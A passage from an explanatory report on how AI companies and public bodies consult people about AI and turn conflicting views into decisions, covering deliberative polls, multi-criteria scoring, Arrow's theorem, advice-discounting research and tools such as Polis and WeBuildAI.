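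Deliberation moved each figure by 7 to 11 points, without adjusting for changes in the control group. After deliberation, the results differed by about 40 points depending on whether the proposal mentioned informing the user. These are different proposals, so participants could consistently answer them differently. But a company that had asked only about informed users could have announced that three-quarters of Americans support the practice, without learning how strongly they object to it being done in secret.

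Meta also chose the four countries. The consultation was about the principles that should guide chatbots, and the proposals fall under twelve questions, such as whether chatbots should be humanlike and which sources they should use. None of the questions covers whether a company should release a chatbot at all.

### The Industry-Wide Forum

The Community Forums led to a version involving several companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* announced it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as members, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. Its stated aims included building trust, supporting industry standards and achieving better "product market fit". The last aim made it partly market research.

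In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated on the same Stanford platform Meta had used. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing, and some of these groups also supplied experts for the panels.

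Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before finalising an action. They wanted agents to tell people they were AI. They also liked the idea of agents that adapt to a user's culture, provided the agent asks about it rather than guessing from location or language.

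These are sensible answers, but it is hard to tell how much the deliberation changed opinions because neither announcement gives percentages from before and after. The Collective Intelligence Project fed its survey findings into the forum, and the survey's respondents had already said they wanted agents to ask first. The discussion may have added that people would accept riskier uses on certain conditions, which is more useful to a designer than general caution.

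Neither Stanford's lab nor Meta names a product that any of the six companies changed because of the forum. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which were security, privacy and safeguards. A company can say this whenever the public agrees with its existing plans. Better evidence of influence would be a named decision that the company would have made differently without the forum. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

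### Nesta's workshops on one tool

Nesta asked people about Consult, a British government tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Between 27 May and 13 June 2025, Nesta held 18 workshops for 144 people, half of them online. Each lasted about three and a half hours, and participants received £70, or £90 if they had to travel. They watched short videos about AI and then about the tool, answered polls and held nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes each.

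By the end, 67% agreed that Consult would benefit the consultation process and 10% disagreed. Fewer, 45%, said the benefits outweighed the risks, while 29% said the opposite. More than three-quarters still worried that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing how the developers planned to address this.

Because everyone was discussing the same tool, Nesta could turn the answers into specific advice. It told the developers, a government team called i.AI, to find stronger protection against manipulation, consider alternatives to OpenAI's model and help users record why they had accepted or rejected a theme. The team accepted the recommendations, planned to have testers try to manipulate the model and said it was already trying out other models. i.AI also said the process had confirmed that many of its decisions were "on the right lines", much as Cohere had said of the forum. But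 i.AI also named steps it would take, which an outsider can later check.

The numbers warrant caution. A quarter of participants lived in North East England, probably because Nesta held workshops in Newcastle, and only 3% lived in the far more populous South East. The developers had also reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance, which gave them some influence over the evidence participants saw.

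The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the session. After Meta's 2023 forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in all four countries. Participants may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an organisation that wants to look trustworthy would welcome such a shift even if it ignored everything else they said.

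Other public bodies have given residents more time. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends, or roughly 25 hours per person, considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county therefore received a list of recommendations with broad support, whereas a deliberative poll mainly produces percentages.

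Consultations with longer sessions usually involve fewer people, which makes their percentages unreliable. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado on proposals from Colorado's AI law. In a group of 52, a percentage can easily be off by more than ten points through chance alone.

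### What discussion does to opinions

In a group, a confident speaker can win over people who would have answered differently alone. People who already agree may talk one another into a more extreme position, which psychologists call group polarisation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for both effects in events held on Stanford's platform. Co-author Ashish Goel leads the team that helped build the platform, so the test is not entirely independent.

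The platform limits each turn to 45 seconds, which prevents long speeches but does not give everyone equal influence. Goyal and colleagues had a language model score 6,232 statements from a 2021 event with 617 participants from 38 American colleges as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). In groups whose statements were half a point more supportive on average, members' opinions moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10.

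On a typical item, 28% of the group said nothing, yet their opinions moved about 0.6 points in the same direction as those of the people who spoke. This fits the idea that people who speak influence those who don't, but the study could not rule out that both were reacting to the same briefing.

A speaker's views were more closely linked to the group's shift when the speaker backed them up well. New ideas made no clear difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to good reasons, but the model scored support by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, not whether they were true or typical. One vivid story about a customer who abused payment extensions could therefore score well.

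The evidence on whether deliberation polarises people is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers in which about half reported more polarisation after deliberation and half reported less. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's classic warning about polarisation concerns groups of like-minded people. A deliberative poll assigns people to groups at random and shows them both sides, which should reduce the risk.

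Disagreement sometimes grew during Meta's forums. In 2022, participants' answers became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions, compared with 2 of 71 in the control group. In 2023, this happened on 4 of 44 questions, compared with 1 in the control group. The difference between the two years suggests that the effect depends heavily on the topic.

A wider spread of opinions can mean that everyone has hardened their position, or that some supporters and sceptics have changed places. To tell these apart, Goyal and colleagues took every pair of participants and checked whether the person keener on a proposal before the event was still keener afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. If every pair keeps its order, τ is 1, however far opinions move.

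On the typical question in 2023, τ was 0.33 for participants and 0.39 for the control group, so about 34% of pairs swapped after deliberation, against 31% without it. The effect was small but consistent, as deliberation produced more swapping on 41 of the 44 questions.

Perhaps more important for anyone planning a survey, nearly a third of pairs in the control group swapped when people answered the same questions twice. Some of those swaps occurred because the researchers broke ties at random. Still, many people don't seem to have settled opinions about chatbots, and a company that surveys them once may record a view that would be different a few weeks later.

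Language models may not be reliable stand-ins for participants, even though using them would avoid the cost of gathering people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated participants with a real deliberative poll, held in South Korea in 2017, on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model tested, the researchers built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. A company that relied on such a simulation could misjudge what the public thinks and what would persuade it.

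### Whether lay people know enough

Developers may object that ordinary people know too little about AI for their opinions to be very useful. Results from Meta's 2023 forum partly support this objection. Chang and colleagues asked participants what kind of data large language models train on. The share who answered correctly was 13% to 28% before the event, depending on the country, and 21% to 41% afterwards, so most people still got it wrong after a weekend with briefings and experts. On another question, the share of correct answers rose by 7 to 21 percentage points across countries.

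Results from the 2024 forum were similar. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* covers about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still struggled with technical points such as hallucinations (false or nonsensical answers that models sometimes give).

People may also become more willing to give an opinion without learning much. Goyal and colleagues report that "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among the 2023 participants and hardly changed in the control group. That would be a problem if Meta had asked participants to choose between training methods.

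People can mostly take part in a consultation without knowing how AI models learn. For example, they can judge whether a chatbot should keep using old conversations without telling anyone if they know what the chatbot would do and how that would affect them. A briefing can explain both in a few minutes.

Nesta's participants also asked whether Consult could handle regional slang and sarcasm, and whether its running costs would cancel out the savings. The developers replied that their testing covered dialects, slang and sarcasm, and that a recent consultation had cost less than £240 in model fees.

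The supplier's customers could likewise say whether they would accept a chatbot that wrongly refuses one request in fifty, but they could not work out that rate themselves. The supplier would have to test the chatbot and include the result in the briefing.

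## How teams weigh conflicting views

The people an organisation consults rarely agree, so someone has to turn their answers into a decision. As a simplified example, suppose a company wants to let adults use its chatbot for romantic role-play. It could open the feature to anyone who enters an adult's date of birth (full release), ask for an identity document first (restricted release), or drop the idea (no release). It has consulted users, parents, a panel of the public, child-safety charities and privacy groups, and received 600 comments.

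### Sorting the comments

A team usually starts by coding the comments, which means giving each point a short label. Two people might label the same 50 comments separately, compare results, and redefine any label they used differently before dividing up the rest. "Negative" is a poor label because it groups a parent who fears for a child with a user who resents showing a passport. "Children will get past the check" and "the company will keep my passport" are better because each describes a problem the company could investigate.

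The team should count people and arguments separately. If 200 parents send in a charity's template letter, they have made one argument. A single teenager who explains how to pass an age check with an older brother's passport may have sent the most useful comment. Software can group people who give similar answers, but the size of a group shows only how common a view is. The team should link each group's label to the original comments, so that anyone who suspects the team softened an objection can check.

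Next, the team works out what people disagree about. Some disagreements are about facts. Parents think most children would get past the identity check, and the product team thinks hardly any would. The company can test this instead of voting or compromising. It can ask a group of teenagers to try a version of the check that doesn't unlock anything, and count how many get past it.

Predictions are harder to test. Users expect the feature to comfort lonely adults, while a psychologist expects those adults to withdraw from other people. A small pilot would probably not show the long-term effect before the company had to decide. The company can at least write down both forecasts and set a date to compare them with what happened.

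Testing doesn't resolve disagreements about values. Two people can agree that an age check would stop 70 out of 100 attempts by minors and still disagree about whether that is good enough. Views can also reflect interests, meaning what people stand to gain or lose. A firm that sells age checks will recommend them, and a product manager's bonus may depend on the launch. Both could be right, but the team has a reason to test what they say. Negotiation sometimes helps, for example if privacy groups would accept a check that deletes the passport image immediately.

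People often argue about facts when they really disagree about values. The University of Utah's *In defense of facts* uses work by the political scientist Roger Pielke to show this in the climate debate. People who want to keep things as they are stress the scientific uncertainty, and people who want to reduce future risk reply with other facts, so the argument moves away from the values behind each position. Asking someone what result would change their mind is a good way to find out what they really object to. A test is worth running if a parent would accept the feature once the check stopped 95 attempts in 100, but more testing will only delay the decision if no figure would satisfy them.

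### Building options and scoring them

Environmental managers have long faced choices like this, and one method they use is structured decision making. The main handbook, *Structured Decision Making* (Gregory, Failing and colleagues, 2012), covers objectives, how to measure them and uncertainty before it covers creating alternatives, and then turns to consequences and trade-offs. *MNRC SDM Workshop*, a set of training slides developed by Michael Runge, contrasts this order with methods that begin with the alternatives. Runge also recommends breaking a problem into parts to keep the science separate from the values, then recombining them to decide.

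If the chatbot team starts with the alternatives, it will argue about whether to demand passports. Somebody is more likely to ask whether there is another way to keep minors out if the team first agrees that adults should benefit and minors should stay out.

Multi-criteria analysis is a way of comparing the options once the team has them. The British government's manual on it, *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), was in use until 2024, when newer guidance replaced it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* gives the steps in order:

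1. List the options and record how each one performs on each criterion.
2. Remove any option that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.
3. Turn performance into scores.
4. Give each criterion a weight.
5. Calculate an overall value for each option and compare it with the cost.
6. Change the scores and weights to see whether the result changes.

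For instance, restricted release with an extra warning screen would be dominated if the screen annoyed adults without stopping any minors. The calculation excludes cost until the fifth step, which prevents a company from counting subscription income in the table as a benefit to adults.

### A worked example

The company scores each option from 0 to 100 on two criteria. Protection of minors is the percentage of attempts by minors that the company expects to stop. Benefit to adults is a judgement based on what users said they wanted. Restricted release scores lower than full release on benefit because some adults would refuse to hand over a passport.

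To combine the scores, the team needs a weight for benefit, *w*, between 0 and 1. Protection gets the rest, 1 − *w*. The total for each option is

*w* × benefit + (1 − *w*) × protection.

The company asks three of the groups it consulted to suggest a value for the weight *w*. Users suggest 0.8, the public panel 0.5, and parents 0.2.

| Option | Benefit to adults | Protection of minors | Users' total (*w* = 0.8) | Panel's total (*w* = 0.5) | Parents' total (*w* = 0.2) |
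|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 90 | 20 | **76** | 55 | 34 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 70 | 62 | **65** | 68 |
| No release | 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 | **80** |

The three groups accept the same scores and no longer disagree about the facts, but each prefers a different option. Testing the identity check again would not lead them to agree unless it changed the scores a lot.

The team can calculate the weights at which the best option changes. Putting the scores into the formula gives 20 + 70*w* for full release, 70 − 10*w* for restricted release and 100 − 100*w* for no release. Restricted release beats full release when 70 − 10*w* is more than 20 + 70*w*, which means *w* is below 0.625. It beats no release when 70 − 10*w* is more than 100 − 100*w*, which means *w* is above 1/3. Restricted release is therefore the best choice for anyone whose weight lies between 1/3 and 0.625.

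The average of the three weights is 0.5, which selects restricted release. If users exaggerated and claimed a weight of 1, the average would rise to about 0.57, and if parents claimed 0, it would fall to about 0.43. Both averages are still in the range for restricted release, so neither group could change the outcome alone.

Now suppose the company requires a protection score of at least 75. Full release scores 20 and restricted release scores 70, so both fail, which leaves only the option of not releasing. The scores and the groups' weights are the same as before, but using a minimum standard instead of averaging has changed the answer. An executive who picks the rule after seeing the table is in effect picking the outcome, and can still truthfully say that the company followed a procedure.

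Averaging lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but a minimum standard does not, which is why *Multi-criteria analysis* covers "non-compensatory" methods in a separate appendix. Choosing either approach is a value judgment. A team that averages accepts that enough enjoyment for adults can justify letting more minors in, while a team that sets a minimum standard rejects that trade-off once the score falls below 75.

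### What the weights and scores leave out

People find it hard to give a criterion a meaningful weight. Most would say that protecting children is more important than entertaining adults, but that judgement ignores how much protection is at stake. If the safest option protected only one more minor in a million than the least safe, many of the same people would probably choose the one that adults liked. The British government's newer guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, therefore recommends "swing weighting", which takes into account the size of the difference between the best and worst options on each criterion.

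If benefit and protection are both scored from 0 to 100, a team can ask people how much they value raising benefit from 0 to 100 compared with raising protection from 0 to 100. Someone who values the two equally gives benefit a weight of 0.5. The users' weight of 0.8 means that one point of benefit is worth four points of protection, so they would let four more of every 100 attempts by minors succeed in exchange for one more point of benefit to adults. Some users might lower their weight if they saw the trade-off in these terms, so it is worth explaining it before they answer.

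The formula also counts every point equally. Stopping 30 attempts instead of 20 adds as much as stopping 100 instead of 90, though a parent might care far more about the last ten. Under the Government Analysis Function's guide, teams on projects that need more rigour work out a separate value for each level of performance.

A table like this also shows which uncertainties deserve attention. Decision Research's *Stakeholder Involvement in Environmental and Risk Deliberations* frames the question as what people don't know and how much it matters. At equal weights, restricted release stays ahead as long as its protection score is above 50, so a company that averages the scores needs only a rough test of the identity check. Under the minimum standard, the choice depends on whether the score is 74 or 75, so the company needs a much more precise test.

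The best response to the table may be to look for another option. Suppose an engineer proposes estimating age from a short video and then deleting it, which scores 55 for benefit and 80 for protection. At equal weights its total is 67.5, more than restricted release, and it also meets the minimum standard. Users would still prefer full release and parents would still prefer no release, but the two rules would now give the same result. This is one reason Runge's slides include going back to earlier stages as a separate step.

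Whatever the company chooses, it should record who still objects and why. Parents may disagree with how it weighed the competing views, while a charity may accept the weighing but predict that teenagers will borrow adults' accounts. If the record includes that prediction and a date for checking it, rather than just noting that "some stakeholders expressed concerns", someone can find out a year later whether the charity was right.

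### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

It may seem simpler to let the groups vote, but with three options a majority vote can fail to produce a winner. Suppose the groups are the same size and rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
| Parents | Restricted release | No release | Full release |
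| Privacy campaigners | No release | Full release | Restricted release |

The privacy campaigners' first choice is no release, and their last is restricted release, under which the company would collect passports. Whichever option the company chooses, two of the three groups would prefer another: two prefer full release to restricted release, two prefer restricted release to no release, and two prefer no release to full release.

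The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. With these rankings, the option that enters last always wins. If the company first votes between full and restricted release, and then puts the winner against no release, no release wins. If it starts with restricted release against no release, full release wins.

The cycle also shows that the scoring table left out a criterion. The privacy campaigners' ranking makes sense only if privacy is added to benefit and protection. No weighting of those two alone could produce it, because the campaigners would have to weight benefit above 0.625 to prefer full release to restricted release, and below about 0.47 to prefer no release to full release.

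The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
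- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. A company that uses a voting method to combine people's rankings into a group ranking therefore has to give up at least one condition, and its choice can affect which option wins.

One well-known method, the Borda count, does not meet the last condition. Voters rank the options, and each option earns more points the higher it is ranked. If first, second and third choices earn three, two and one points, the three groups in the worked example would give restricted release 7 points, full release 6 and no release 5. But if users pretended to like restricted release least, all three options would tie on 6. When critics objected to this kind of manipulation, Jean-Charles de Borda is said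 to have replied that he intended his method for honest people.

Arrow's theorem does not imply that every vote ends in a cycle, so political theorists who conclude from it that the will of the people is an illusion go too far, at least for consultation. In the worked example, the options run from strict to permissive, and each group likes an option less the further it is from the group's favourite. Such preferences are called "single-peaked". Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. If each group in the example has one vote, restricted release ranks first. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's cycle cannot arise from single-peaked preferences.

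Christian List and colleagues found in a 2013 study, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. People who still disagree about the answer may come to agree that they are choosing between more and less protection, which makes a cycle less likely.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. Scores and grades contain more information, and some ways of combining them, such as ranking options by their median grade, meet suitably reworded versions of all the theorem's conditions. Arrow said in 2012 that grading "changes the nature of voting". But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. The average weight of 0.5 in the worked example relies on a similar assumption, that a weight of 0.8 means the same to a user as it would to a parent. Arrow originally thought that comparing the strength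 of different people's preferences made no sense. A team can make the comparison more reasonable by using clear scales and swing weights, but it cannot prove the comparison right.

The problem can arise even when a team doesn't use scores. Kenneth May pointed out in 1954 that comparing options on several criteria can work like a vote. If a team ranks its options on three criteria and picks whichever wins on most of them, it can end up in the same kind of cycle.

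### Four ways to decide

A company that keeps the final decision can treat a vote or a set of scores as information, but it still needs a rule for deciding. The rules below give different results for the three options and three groups in the worked example.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No release | The groups do not all agree on any change, so nothing changes |
| Majority | Restricted release | It beats each of the others by two groups to one |
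| Minimum standard for protection | No release | Only this option scores at least 75 |
| Named decision-maker | Any of the three | The decision-maker chooses and explains why |

Consensus works best in a small group whose members must carry out the decision together, or where any one of them could be seriously harmed. Members cannot outvote each other, so they have a reason to keep looking for an option like the video check. But if they still disagree, the default stands. The role-play feature does not exist yet, so disagreement leaves it unreleased, but the same disagreement would have kept it on sale if it were already out. Consensus also favours whoever can hold out longer, and a company usually has more time and staff than a parents' group.

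A majority vote is quick and treats everyone equally, so it suits choices that affect most people in much the same way. It can also be reliable on questions of fact. Condorcet showed that if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each person is more likely to be wrong, the majority will almost certainly be wrong too.

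Majority voting ignores how much people care and leaves out anyone without a vote, such as the minors whom the feature might harm. It can also give a different result from averaging. Suppose 60 people out of 100 share the parents' weight of 0.2, 20 have a weight of 0.5 and 20 have a weight of 0.8. A clear majority wants no release, but the average weight is 0.38, which still leads to restricted release.

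The case for minimum standards is strongest where rights are at stake and the people at risk cannot speak or bargain for themselves. Such standards also let a company consider facts that preferences leave out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich and Paul is poor. Paul wants some of Peter's money, and Peter wants to keep it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences would stay the same. A rule based only on preferences has to treat a transfer from Peter to Paul the same way in both cases, even though in the second it would take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one. Likewise, a company may think that minors' safety deserves more weight than the number of people who asked for it would suggest.

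But someone has to set the minimum, and a small difference can decide the result. The choice of 75 is arbitrary, and a company that wanted to launch could choose 70 instead. Setting the minimum before anyone knows the scores makes it harder to pick a number that gives the desired result. Too many minimums can also rule out every option. If the company required at least 50 for benefit as well as 75 for protection, none of the three original options would pass.

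Unlike a formula, a named decision-maker who gives reasons can recognise that one teenager's comment matters more than 200 identical letters, deal with a problem that nobody had scored, and decide before the information goes out of date. People also know whom to blame. This approach is the closest of the four to how consultation normally works, since the organisation keeps the decision. A company can also set a minimum standard and let an executive choose freely among the options that meet it. The main risk is that the decision-maker does not take opposing views seriously, and there is a lot of evidence that people tend not to.

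### How people discount advice they disagree with

Psychologists usually study how people weigh others' views by asking someone for an estimate, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies. In estimation tasks, people moved on average about a third of the way from their own answer to the adviser's.

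Suppose a manager thinks 10 out of 100 minors would get past the identity check, and a charity thinks 40 would. If the manager moves a third of the way toward the charity's estimate, the revised estimate is 20. Giving both estimates equal weight would produce 25, which is more accurate if the true figure is 30, as we assume when scoring the worked example.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. People most often compromised between their own view and the advice, and seldom adopted the advice completely. In some of the experiments, however, they ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

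Already having an opinion seems to be a large part of the problem. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. Half gave their own estimate, saw five others and then gave a final answer. The other half saw six estimates without knowing what the food was, so they could not form an opinion first. Those who did not know the food were less confident but more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories against 76 for those who did. The students who had given their own estimate kept it unchanged in just over half of cases.

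Averaging the six estimates would have beaten both groups, with an error of about 55 calories. In a second experiment, students who knew the food did worse even though nobody had asked them for an initial estimate. So managers who avoid announcing a view before reading the comments may still be influenced by one they already hold.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2005) reported that people tend to give less weight to advice that is further from their own view. In six later experiments, described in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people also gave little weight to advice very close to their own view, because they often saw no need to change. Distant advice still moved their answers more in absolute terms, but by a smaller share of the gap between their view and the advice.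 A strong objection may therefore have more effect than a mild one, though less than it should.

Schultze and colleagues also found that people became more confident in their own opinion when they received advice close to it. Consulting people who agree with its plans may likewise make a company more certain of them, even if it learns nothing new.

*Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* shows that it can be rational for people to ignore advice far from their own view when they know their own competence better than the adviser's. If a stranger says that 95 out of 100 minors would get past the check, the manager may reasonably suspect that the stranger knows little about it. The manager can test that suspicion by finding out how the stranger arrived at 95. The argument for ignoring distant advice is much weaker when the disagreement is about values, because there is no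 correct answer that could show the adviser to be incompetent.

Power seems to make people less willing to listen. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports a survey of 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. Coworkers rated those who felt more powerful as less likely to take advice. In two further studies, the researchers varied how powerful participants felt, and those who felt more powerful again took less advice. In the last study, they were also less accurate. Greater confidence appeared to explain much of the effect. Kämmer and colleagues report that people in groups are also more confident and use less advice, so giving the decision to a committee is not an obvious solution.

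Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where students or other lay people usually get advice from anonymous strangers. Kämmer and colleagues also found weaker evidence of discounting when people choose between options than when they estimate a number. A release decision is a choice between options, so executives may not give critics a third of the weight.

Studies of public officials are closer to the situation of a company reading comments. In *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree* (Butler and Dynes, 2015), American state legislators and local officials read a letter that appeared to come from a constituent. Half, chosen at random, got a letter that supported their own position, and the other half got one that opposed it. Officials who read an opposing letter were less likely to think that the writer understood the issue or felt strongly about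 it, and more likely to suspect a form letter from an interest group. A company can check for form letters by counting identical comments, which is another reason to code comments before anyone argues about them.

Officials may also be selective about research findings. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) describes experiments on how policymakers, practitioners and researchers respond to evaluations of development programmes. Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid relatively little attention to how precise the results were. If product managers do the same, an encouraging test of the identity check on 40 teenagers might persuade them almost as much as one on 4,000.

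Companies can set minimum standards before comments arrive, have people who are not responsible for the launch categorize the comments, and give the decision-maker the arguments without the names of the groups behind them. These precautions follow reasonably from the research, but none of these experiments tested them on a company deciding whether to release an AI product.

In a separate experiment by Butler and Dynes, American adults who had to explain their own position became much more likely to discount opposing opinions. An executive who defends a launch to staff in March may therefore be more likely to discount objections in April. The company should still ask the executive for reasons, but only after the executive has read the objections, and it should ask for an answer to the strongest one.

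## Software that summarises and combines opinions

Two people can sort 600 comments in a few days, but public bodies often get far more. The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). An AI company with millions of users could easily get as many. Software can do much of the synthesis, but somebody still has to decide what it looks for, and that decision can change which opinions reach the people in charge.

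### Polis

Polis is an open-source website on which large groups of people vote on one another's opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. The organiser posts an open question, and can add a few statements to get people started.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic.
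3. Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
4. A statistical method called principal components analysis turns the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together.
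5. A clustering algorithm divides the map into between two and five opinion groups.
6. Polis ranks the statements by how much support they have across all the groups.

The software uses only the votes and does not analyse the wording. For the ranking, it first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2).

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from having too much effect. If nobody in a group has voted, the estimate is 1/2, and if two people have voted and both agreed, it is 3/4 instead of 1.

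Suppose the electricity supplier uses Polis to ask 1,000 customers about its chatbot, and all of them vote on two statements. Statement A is that the chatbot should decide every request for more time to pay. Statement B is that the chatbot may grant these requests, but only a person may refuse one. Polis sorts the customers into a group of 800 who mostly welcome automation and a group of 200 who mostly distrust it.

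| Statement | Support in the group of 800 | Support in the group of 200 | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (720 people) | 20% (40 people) | **76%** | 721/802 × 41/202 ≈ 0.18 |
| B | 65% (520 people) | 65% (130 people) | 65% | 521/802 × 131/202 ≈ **0.42** |

A has the most supporters, but B has the highest Polis score. The supplier therefore has to decide whether it wants the most supporters or support from both groups.

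The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority", and that one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring highly. The group's size hardly matters. If the smaller group in the example had only 20 members and voted in the same proportions, A would have 88% support overall and would still score lower than B.

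The large group can block statements in the same way. Suppose a third statement, that customers in debt should always be able to reach a person, has 95% support in the group of 200 but only 20% in the group of 800. Its score is 0.19, about as low as A's. A supplier that read only the top of the ranking would miss a request that nearly everyone in the smaller group supports. Polis also lists the statements most typical of each group, so the supplier should read those lists too. Small and colleagues acknowledge that participants cannot mark a statement as important to them, so even then the supplier would not know how much people care.

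The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan in 2015, in a consultation on whether and how Uber should operate there. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as an opportunity to raise standards generally. Participants also broadly supported requiring drivers to have liability insurance. A survey with fixed questions could easily have included a question about manners and missed the agreement.

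The organisers still had a lot of influence. Moderators removed about half the statements because they were unclear or irrelevant, or repeated an earlier point. Small and colleagues accept that moderation can introduce bias and that early statements tend to collect more votes than late ones.

The ranking also depends on how the software draws the groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) applied Polis's method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election in which 2,836 voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval, with supporters across the political range, but the method ranked him 11th out of 12 because he scored badly in the groups that the clustering had produced.

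Missing votes make this worse. In the typical Polis conversation that Blair and colleagues looked at, participants had cast only about 15% of the possible votes. When the researchers hid votes from the French data to imitate how Polis chooses which statements to show, the ranking became unreliable. With few votes left, it tended to run opposite to the ranking based on all the votes. The real software may do somewhat better, because Polis updates its groups as votes come in, whereas the researchers' version grouped people once at the end.

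Blair and colleagues propose using many groupings instead of one. To score a statement, the software would go through each of the other statements, divide people into those who approve of it and those who do not, and check how much support the statement being scored has in both groups. The score is the average of these results. In their tests, this method gave much more stable rankings when votes were missing.

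They also compare Polis with Remesh, a platform that scores a statement by its approval in the least supportive group. B would also score highest under Remesh's rule, but the two rules can disagree. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them support a statement. Remesh's score is highest when 60% of each group agrees. Polis's score is highest when 30 people in each group agree, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one. Both rules are supposed to find common ground, so an organiser should choose between them before seeing the results.

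### WeBuildAI

In Polis, people have to vote on every statement themselves, which is impractical for decisions an organisation makes many times a week, such as which food bank should get a donation. WeBuildAI, a system from 2019, instead built a model of each stakeholder's preferences and used those models to cast the votes.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes an early stage of the work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes donated food to hundreds of organisations. The voters were a few dozen people who represented donors and recipients, delivered the food or worked for the non-profit. Each answered questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and many answered up to 100. For example, a voter might have to choose between a nearby pantry that received food yesterday and a distant one that has had none for a month.

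The software used each person's answers to build a model of how they made such choices. When a new donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count (*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, 2026). A volunteer who dislikes long drives and a pantry manager who worries about neglected areas can therefore both influence every delivery without attending a meeting.

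The models predicted people's choices between two recipients with roughly 90% accuracy. That is impressive for 100 questions or fewer, but it measures how well a model imitates a person, not whether the food went to places that needed it more or whether the person would have been happy with the result of the vote.

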